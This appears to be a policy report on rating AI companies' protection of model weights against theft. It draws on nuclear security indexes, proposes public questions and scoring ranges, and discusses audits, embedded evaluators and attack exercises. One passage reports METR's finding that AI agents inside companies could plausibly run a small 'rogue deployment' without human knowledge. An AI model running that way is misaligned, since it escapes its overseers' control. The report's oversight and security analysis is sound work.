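Some questions won't apply to every company. The 16 companies averaged 92 percent on their promise to label AI-generated images and sound, far more than on protecting weights. But Wang and colleagues explain that half of them made no such models and received the points automatically. The other half averaged 84 percent. A security rating would have the same problem if it asked about protecting weights, because some companies give theirs away. It should mark such questions "not applicable" for those companies and leave them out of their totals.

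### Promises instead of laws

Nuclear operators follow rules that someone else wrote, whereas AI companies mostly write their own, and some may have none. METR, a research group that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with a published safety framework in 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, although 20 had agreed to write one.

Giving points for promises would reward vague ones. One company promised to make it "extremely difficult" for criminals, and eventually states, to steal its weights. Stelling and colleagues scored this 0 percent on one of their criteria because it contained no measurable threshold. An earlier version of Anthropic's framework promised a standard that would stop theft by states, but *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that without a fuller plan this was no better than "trust us". A rater should treat such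 promises as unknowns, because they don't show whether the defences are strong or weak.

Grading companies on whether they keep their own promises would be even worse, because the company that promised least would find it easiest to get full marks. The rater should ask every company the same questions and, where possible, ask about past events that someone outside the company can confirm.

NTI can also score countries against long-standing IAEA guidance. AI companies have no equivalent, and the law is still changing. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* includes the California, New York and Illinois laws among the building blocks of a national system. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI published it on 2 June 2026, a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI and alongside a bipartisan draft bill. A rating tied to any one of these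 texts could soon be out of date. The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers the relevant state laws and the EU code as background but does not grade companies against them, which seems the right use for now.

Copying questions from an official text can also make them unclear. Wang and colleagues took all 30 of their questions word for word from the promises. Two of them separately answered every question for every company, and they disagreed on 117 of 480 answers, or 24 percent. Two people guessing at random would have disagreed on about half. Even a yes-or-no question leaves plenty of room for opinion unless the rater defines what counts as a yes.

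### Ten questions a company could answer in public

A rater can judge whether a question is safe by considering what a thief would do differently after reading a yes or a no. The ten questions below seem to pass this test.

| Question | What would count as a yes |
|---|---|
| Has a named outside body tested the company's defences within the past year? | The tester confirms the month, and that the test covered systems holding model weights |
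| Has the company decided which attackers its defences must stop? | A written description, or a RAND level, for its most capable model |
| Does an outside certificate cover the systems that hold unreleased models? | The certificate's description of its scope |
| Does a named executive run a programme against insider threats? | The person's name and duties |
| Do written rules limit access to model weights to staff who need it? | The general rule, without names or numbers |
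| Does the company keep a list of outside organisations that hold its unreleased models? | A signed statement that it checked the list within the past year |
| Has it promised to tell a government about any theft of weights? | A promise with a deadline that covers thefts in which nobody is hurt |
| Can the head of security delay the release of a model? | A company document that grants this power |
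| Does it pay outsiders who report flaws in its systems? | An open reward programme |
| Has the board received a report within the past year on faults that tests found? | The date of the report, but not its contents |

The question about attackers corresponds to NTI's question about a design basis threat. The question about reporting thefts covers the gap in California's law. The question about delaying a release is worth asking because the Future of Life Institute found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without its leaders' agreement.

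Reward programmes should be the easiest to check, since outsiders need to know about a reward before they will report flaws for it. Yet of the 16 companies Wang and colleagues scored, eight got zero on their promise to offer such rewards. On each of the three questions about weights, at least one company had published enough to get a yes, so other companies could probably disclose more without much risk. Only Anthropic had disclosed an insider programme.

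The outside test needs another rule, because a company could hire a friendly tester. The Future of Life Institute now asks companies whether the outsiders who evaluate their models have financial ties to the company, a role in its governance or a commercial dependence on it. A security rater could ask the same about testers and publish the answers.

NTI's sabotage ranking has two questions on whether a country requires stronger protection where sabotage would release more radiation. The equivalent question for an AI company would be whether it protects its more dangerous models more strictly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all written this into their safety frameworks, so the question would not distinguish the leading companies.

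Other questions would reveal too much. A rater should not ask publicly where the weights are, who can copy them, which security products the company uses, how testers got in, or which flaws remain open. Alarm settings are just as sensitive. If an alarm goes off when more than 10 gigabytes leave a system in a day, a thief who knew the limit could take 9 gigabytes a day and have a one-terabyte model in less than four months.

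A company could put itself at risk by publicly answering some questions that a country can answer safely. For example, NTI asks publicly whether a country's rules require a second person, or cameras, in the most sensitive areas. The answer reveals little about any one site, because a national rule covers many sites and an operator may do more than the rule requires. But if an AI company admitted that one employee acting alone could copy its model weights, a thief would know that he needed to bribe only one person. The company should answer this question privately, to a trusted reviewer.

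### Why companies stay silent

Companies have commercial as well as security reasons for saying little about their security. A company can be sued or fined if a public statement about its security turns out to be wrong. Contracts with customers and suppliers may forbid disclosure, and competitors might learn from it which suppliers a company relies on. Wang and colleagues add that a company may not have the right to publish information it has shared with governments or other companies.

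A rater could ask companies to choose one of these reasons for every question they refuse to answer, and print the reason next to the blank so that readers could judge it. "Commercial secrecy" would be a poor reason for withholding the month of a security test, because a competitor would gain almost nothing from knowing it. It would be a better reason for withholding a list of business partners, which is why the question above is only whether the list exists.

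Companies also have a reason to answer, since many of their customers care about security. A company with a good answer would often want to advertise it, so silence from a company may be a slightly worse sign than silence from a nuclear state. But silence still doesn't show that the answer is no, because a cautious legal department can keep good answers secret too.

The number of companies that answer will depend on who reads the rating. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study of Ranking Digital Rights, which has scored technology and telephone companies on users' rights since 2015. The study found that the ranking gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information that strengthened their movements. Large customers could do more than campaigners by writing the ten questions into their contracts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments write independent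 audits into their purchasing rules, and a government could require answers to a public rating in the same way.

NTI's practice of sending out draft scores would work well with so few companies. The Future of Life Institute sent out its survey on 20 April 2026 and stopped collecting evidence about six weeks later, on 3 June. That is less than half the time NTI gave governments in 2023. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. A rater should also show whether each answer is based on a document, an outsider's confirmation or only the company's word. The Future of Life Institute has to assume that companies' official reports are true, and a rater working from public evidence will often have to do the same.

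Wang and colleagues found that companies often retired old pages or put important documents several layers deep in their websites, so a rater should save a copy of everything it relies on. The researchers also ignored leaks and press reports because they wanted companies to control their own scores. This is fair to the companies, but it would exclude most of what the public knows about break-ins. A rater could list known incidents beside the score without deducting points for them, since journalists investigate famous companies more than obscure ones.

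### Two companies and ten questions

Suppose a rater scores two invented companies on the ten questions, each worth 10 points. Company A has six yeses, two noes and two unknowns. Company B has three yeses and seven unknowns.

If *y*, *n* and *u* are the numbers of yeses, noes and unknowns, there are three simple ways to score a company:

unknowns as zero = 100 × *y* ÷ (*y* + *n* + *u*)

unknowns dropped = 100 × *y* ÷ (*y* + *n*)

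range = from 100 × *y* ÷ (*y* + *n* + *u*) to 100 × (*y* + *u*) ÷ (*y* + *n* + *u*)

| Method | Company A | Company B | Which leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknowns as zero | 60 | 30 | A |
| Unknowns dropped | 75 | 100 | B |
| Range | 60–80 | 30–100 | Impossible to say |
| Range after a reviewer confirms six of B's unknowns as yes | 60–80 | 90–100 | B |

Counting unknowns as zero gives B the score it would get if it had admitted to seven failings. Dropping them gives B a perfect score for answering three questions, and any company could get the same result by answering only where it does well. The two methods rank the companies in opposite orders from the same evidence.

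The ranges overlap, so the public evidence does not show which company has more of these protections. If a trusted reviewer confirmed that six of B's unknowns were yeses, B would have more. If the reviewer instead found that six were noes, B's range would be 30–40 and A would be clearly ahead.

A rater could still produce a ranking by assuming that each unknown is as likely to be a yes as a no, but nothing in the evidence supports those odds. Under that assumption, A would have an expected score of 70 and B of 65. A would be ahead half the time, B a quarter of the time, and they would tie the rest of the time. But B may be silent because its answers are bad, or because its lawyers forbid all public statements on security, and the odds of a yes would be very different in the two cases.

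### Publishing ranges and answers

A rater should publish the range for each company and rank two companies only if their ranges don't overlap. This will often produce groups instead of a list from first to last. Journalists may find that disappointing, but in those cases the rater doesn't know enough to put every company in order.

Ranges also separate security from assurance, which NTI's total score combines. The width of a range shows how much a company has left unanswered. A's range is 20 points wide and B's is 70, so the rater can report that B is less open without claiming that it is less secure.

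Ranges, however, give companies a reason to hide bad answers. A company that admits that its answer to a question is no lowers the top of its range without raising the bottom, so it does better by staying silent. NTI avoids this by giving a zero for both a no and a blank. A rater can keep most of that advantage by printing the bottom of the range first and advising cautious buyers to use it. Company B would then have a strong reason to prove its good answers, because each one would add 10 points to the figure that buyers look at.

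Even a range of scores is misleading if every question counts equally. Company A's two "no" answers might be about its list of outside copies and its insider programme, which would leave two ways for a thief to get a model. The rating should therefore show the answers, grouped by the kind of theft they help to prevent, before any total.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who made AI Lab Watch, wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he did not feel great about the site's numbers, including its totals, and saw it mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why it then had so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing. Both had a point, but readers remember the first number they see on a page. NTI's assessment of radioactive sources has no scores or ranks, and an AI rating could also omit them for its first edition or two, while its makers learn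 how many answers they can get.

If the rater publishes totals, an outside team should check them first. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, ranks countries on innovation. According to WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2025* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre assessed the ranking's statistical model in June 2025, and WIPO took its suggestions into account before calculating the final ranks. For an AI rating, the outside team could try different weights and different assumptions about the unknowns, and report which companies change places.

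### Answers that expire

NTI published the last two editions of its index more than three years apart. National laws change slowly enough for that interval to work, but in the same time a company can release several models, move its data and replace its head of security. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it automatically when those conditions no longer apply.

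A public rating could give each answer an expiry date. A yes for an outside test would last a year, and a yes for a written rule would last until the company changed the rule. The rater would recheck the affected answers immediately after a major new model or a known break-in. An expired yes should become an unknown rather than a no, because the protection may still be there. For example, if Company A's outside test expired, its score range would widen from 60–80 to 50–80 until it arranged a new one.

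*Beyond Corporate Promises*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that it could take years to develop even the option of protecting some model weights against states, because so many untrusted people use the models. A rater should be sceptical of a company that reports gaining this protection within a few months.

Frequent updates make it harder to compare scores over time. The Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year and limits this problem by changing few questions. Its 2026 edition kept 35 questions from the previous one and added two. If a security rater changes more than that, it will have to rescore earlier editions using the copies it saved, as NTI does.

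### Could a rating do harm?

The most obvious danger is that thieves would use the rating to find the weakest company. Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness about how companies protect their weights could undermine that protection. The ten questions leave out the details needed to plan a theft, but a company with many "no" answers would still look like an easy target. The rater could reduce this risk by privately telling the company about each "no" answer 90 days before publishing it, to give the company time to improve.

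A public security ranking would also be less useful to an AI thief than to a nuclear thief. A nuclear thief can choose the worst-guarded store because its plutonium is as good as any other, but someone who wants the most capable AI model has to steal it from a company that has it. Someone content with a less capable model can download an open-weight one for free. A rater that collects only publishable answers also has no secret files to steal.

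The complaint that a rating would reward paperwork is harder to answer. A company could earn three of the ten yeses with little more than a day's writing, by naming an executive, adopting a rule on access and promising to report thefts. These steps have some value, because staff can appeal to a written rule and a government can hold a company to a promise, but a company could take all three without changing anything else.

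Questions about events are harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, but a company could still earn a yes by ordering an easy test every year. Brundage and colleagues fear that audits could also become box-ticking. They want auditors to set their own criteria, and they want standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A public rater can't impose these rules, but it can require testers to state who chose the targets and whether anything was off limits. The rater would still learn only that the test took place, not how well the defences held.

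A high score could also make people too confident. A company could answer yes to all ten questions and still have its best model stolen by an intelligence agency, because none of the questions tests whether it could prevent such a theft. If officials took a score of 100 as proof of safety and cancelled their own checks, the rating would do more harm than good.

Without a rating, though, customers and officials would still judge companies' security by reputation and advertising. A rater can limit overconfidence by calling the result "protections confirmed, out of ten" instead of a security score. It can also list beside the result the kinds of attackers for which the answers can't show whether a company is protected, which for now would include every well-funded state.

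## Letting reviewers see what the public cannot

To find out whether a company could stop a thief, someone has to examine its defences and keep most of what they see confidential. Governments have let foreign experts do this at nuclear sites since 1995, when the IAEA set up IPPAS, its advisory service on physical protection. AI companies have recently begun to let in outside reviewers too, though mostly to study questions other than theft.

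### How an IPPAS mission works

A mission starts with a request from the government. The IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Guidelines* (2014) leave final responsibility for security with the state. The government chooses the subjects for review, such as transport or computer security. The IAEA then selects experts with the right skills and asks the government to confirm them. The visit lasts about two weeks.

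NEI Magazine describes a seven-person mission to Zimbabwe, which uses nuclear technology in medicine, mining and farming. An expert from Côte d'Ivoire led the team, which included experts from Canada, Egypt, Turkey, the United States and Zambia, and one IAEA staff member. The team met the country's radiation regulator and officials from the president's office and several ministries, including defence and transport.

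The experts compare what they see with international guidance and discuss it with their hosts as colleagues. The Stanley Center's *Making the IAEA IPPAS General and Sustainable* (2019) quotes the guidelines, which describe a mission as "not a regulatory inspection or an audit against set codes and standards". The experts don't give a pass or fail, and their report goes to the host government, which decides whether anyone else may read it.

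This arrangement suits a government that wants advice, because officials have less reason to hide a broken alarm if the findings will stay private. It is much less useful to other governments, because the host chooses what the review covers, can reject a reviewer and can withhold the report.

NTI's 2023 Index gave countries points for missions regardless of what the missions found, from 1 for planning one to 5 for publishing the full report. (Economist Impact worded the top score ambiguously. Read literally, it gives 5 to any country with a mission in the past five years, which would make the lower scores for recent missions pointless.) Going from 0 to 5 added roughly 1.5 points out of 100 to a country's score in the theft ranking. Two countries that had recent missions and published nothing would both have got 3, even if one mission found no problems and the other found broken alarms at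 every site.

The IAEA also praises countries for hosting its missions. After one in Belarus, the head of its nuclear security division said that the country had shown "strong commitment" by hosting it, NEI Magazine reported. She has a point, since a government that knew its sites were in a terrible state might not invite foreigners to look at them. But if NTI scored the experts' findings, governments would probably publish fewer of them or stop inviting the experts. Reviewers of AI companies face the same choice between giving frank advice in private and giving a verdict that other people can use.

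### Five kinds of reviewer

| Reviewer | What it would see | What it would publish | Who would pay | How its independence could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private auditor | Records, systems and staff covered by the contract | An opinion and a summary | Usually the company | It fears losing the client |
| Government institute | The same, plus intelligence about attackers | Whatever the government releases | Taxpayers | Ministers want national companies to succeed |
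| Evaluator inside the company | Daily work and internal tools | Regular reports, after redactions | The company, donors or a shared fund | It needs the company's goodwill |
| Staff of a rival company | What the host is willing to show | A joint statement | Each company | Each goes easy on the other, or tries to harm it |
| Attack team | The defences it tries to beat | Pass or fail | The company or a large customer | The company sets an easy test |

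AI companies have tried parts of all five, but rarely to find out whether someone could steal their models.

### Private auditors

Brundage and colleagues make a detailed case for private auditors who would read confidential material and publish their conclusions, as financial auditors do. Their audits would cover the theft of models, along with misuse, malfunctions and wider social harm. Auditors would interview staff, read records of how the company makes decisions, and examine how it trains its models. The company could let only a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive documents, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

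Some audits depend much more than others on trusting the company, so the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, which the paper describes as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all advanced AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading developers.

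RAND's security levels describe which attackers a company's defences should stop, while an AAL describes how much confidence the auditor's findings deserve. A company could claim SL4 and have the claim checked only at AAL-1, so readers would still be relying largely on its word. AAL-1 is probably too weak for rating security against theft, because an auditor who examined only the servers the company presented would miss a copy of the weights on a researcher's laptop.

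The company normally pays for its own audit, and an auditor that reports bad news may not get the next contract. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and people to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. They also propose a body to supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, so they have a stake in the idea, though they also know more than most people about how reviews go wrong.

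OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law includes third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the blueprint doesn't state the prerequisites for these audits. A law on security audits would need at least an agreed standard and enough qualified people to apply it. RAND's experts disagreed about what its highest security levels require, so agreeing on a standard may take longer than passing the law.

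### Reviewers inside the company

METR has carried out the broadest trial so far. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided what confidential information it could release. METR then wrote a public report, which the companies had no right to approve. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very robust.

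METR acknowledged the weaknesses of this arrangement. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could leave without a public announcement, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the main assessment. It said that its work depends on good relations with the companies and that this had influenced its choices. These terms may be acceptable for a first attempt, but they don't suit a rating, which has to compare companies.

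In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and a place to work in its offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to see this information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can still require some sensitive findings to be redacted.

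METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to tell readers about the redactions, so they at least know how much is missing.

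Even so, METR learned things that outsiders could not have. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document, where its central estimate was just below two and it called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought that the company's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

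METR has also publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had since appeared. This is more useful than a simple endorsement because readers learn which part of the argument to distrust.

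These reviews show that reviewers can work with a company's secrets and still publicly disagree with it, but none of them tested whether a thief could copy the weights. It is still unknown how a company would react to a reviewer who wanted to publish that its best model was easy to steal.

### Who pays and who can end the arrangement

Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. The announcement lists testing models and their safeguards, but not testing the company's protection against theft. Anthropic also admits that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Stanciuc notes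 that Anthropic itself considers pooled or government funding better than paying its evaluator directly.

Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, which a small auditor might not be. But it earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a reason to avoid alarming them. METR, a non-profit, has different weaknesses. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those companies' staff.

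Gyges is right about authority. A company can ask a reviewer it invited to leave, and the reviewer knows this. His point about social ties is harder to act on, because nearly everyone who understands how these companies work has friends at one. NTI's expert panel has a similar problem. A reviewing organisation can disclose such ties and keep the people who have them out of the final judgement, which is probably the most a small field can manage.

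Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that many risks depend on a company's procedures and controls as much as on the model, so an outsider who tests only the finished model will miss them. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the argument fits security well, because no test of a model can reveal who is able to copy it. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

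Reviewers also become targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers failed to reach its internal data through a part of its system that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security. Reviewers can reduce this danger by working on the company's own equipment, since the secrets never need to leave the building. This may also let the company see what the reviewers are looking at.

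### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed at the end of November 2026 that Congress make outside review compulsory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and slower development at the frontier. Anthropic says it has taken first steps towards following them voluntarily.

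Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Amodei first called for evaluators inside companies in a September essay, which also drew criticism. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

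Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make outside review a bad idea, and Anthropic would have to admit reviewers too. The interest matters more for details such as who chooses the reviewer and what the company may redact. In the earlier essay, Amodei compared evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But bank supervisors answer to a government, and a bank can't dismiss them. A law could give evaluators the same protection, which would answer Gyges's objection about authority.

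It would not do so if the company still picked its own evaluator. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an earlier framework for legislation, proposed that developers engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, which seems to leave the choice to them. An agency could instead collect a fee from every large developer and assign reviewers from an approved list, so that a reviewer would lose nothing by giving a company a bad report.

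### Governments, rivals and attack teams

A government institute with security-cleared staff could use secret intelligence, which private reviewers lack, about who is trying to break into AI companies and how. This could be important, because most state attacks seem never to become public. A government can also demand access by law. But ministers who want their country's companies to lead the world may not welcome a damaging report, and politicians can weaken an independent agency, as the American nuclear regulator shows. Institutes in Britain and the United States already test AI models, but mainly for what the models can do, not how well companies guard them.

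Peer review between companies would be the closest equivalent to an IPPAS mission. An engineer who protects one company's weights would know where to look for weaknesses at another. But the reviewer would also learn a competitor's methods, and might write a mild report knowing that the competitor's engineers would review their own company next. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's released models and published the results, but neither had to reveal how it guards its weights. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies have tried to share evidence about risk privately and found it very difficult, for social and legal reasons. Letting a competitor inspect their security would be even harder.

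An attack exercise tests the defences themselves. Given a budget, a time limit and a starting point, such as an ordinary employee's login, a hired team could try to copy a dummy file that the company protects exactly as it protects its weights. Companies already hire people to break into their systems, and METR's report on the four companies drew on an exercise inside Anthropic in which testers played the attackers. The public could safely learn what kind of attacker the team imitated and whether the team got the file.

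A fail would be much more informative than a pass. If a team gets the file once, a real attacker with the same skills could probably do so too. But if a team makes five independent attempts, each with a 20 percent chance of success, the company will stop all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) and pass despite weak defences. To rule out a 10 percent chance of success per attempt with 95 percent confidence, the company would have to withstand 29 attempts in a row. An exercise of a few weeks also can't imitate a state hacking group that stays inside a network for years.

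A company that could choose which results to publish would publish only its passes. It should therefore agree before the test to publish the result after a fixed delay, say 90 days, whether it passes or fails. The delay would give the company time to fix the weaknesses the team had exploited, and thieves could learn nothing from its silence in the meantime. For a public rating, an attack exercise would work best together with an audit, because the attack team might not be able to tell whether the dummy file had the same protection as the real weights, and an auditor could check.

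### What the public summary must contain

Outsiders learn little from a good review if they read only that "independent experts found our security to be strong". Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The public version of a security review can leave out faults that haven't been fixed, but it needs enough detail for readers to judge how much the conclusion covers. The entries below are invented.

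| Part of the summary | An entry that says little | An entry that readers can use |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Our AI systems" | All systems holding unreleased weights, including copies at two outside firms |
| Date | "2026" | 2 March to 24 April 2026, valid for a year or until the weights move to another data centre |
| Access | "Full cooperation" | Six weeks on site and 25 interviews with staff the reviewers chose, but no access to supplier contracts |
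| Standard | "Industry best practice" | RAND's list for SL3, with one measure missing |
| Reviewer's interests | "An independent firm" | The company paid the fee, and one reviewer worked there until 2024 |
| Not examined | Nothing listed | Tampered chips, break-ins at offices, attacks by intelligence agencies |

Publishing "one measure missing" reveals that the company has a gap, but not where it is. If only one or two measures could be missing, even that would reveal too much, and the reviewer should wait to publish until the company has closed the gap.

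METR's reviews contain good models for some of these entries. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's first risk report, METR (2025) saw both the complete and redacted drafts and commented on the company's redactions. In an updated version of its review of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) tried to mark every conclusion that drew on unpublished evidence. It also stated that it had not judged whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out, so a reader can ask the next reviewer to check.

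Cotra, who works at METR, thinks evaluators should go further and publish as much of their evidence as possible. If they publish only a verdict, nobody can tell whether they investigated well, and companies can get away with hiring friendly evaluators. She is writing about the danger of losing control of AI, where evidence from one company can help others make their models safer. Evidence about locks and passwords can help a thief, so a security reviewer has to withhold more. But the reviewer could publish its methods in advance, and describe each fault once the company has repaired it. A second reviewer could also read the first one's confidential notes and report whether they support the verdict.

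A rater should use these summaries to settle particular questions, such as those the invented company B left unanswered, and give no points for the review itself. Otherwise companies would get credit for an inspection whatever it found, as NTI's scoring of IPPAS missions allows. If a summary does not state what the reviewers had access to, the rater should leave the answers that depend on that summary marked unknown.
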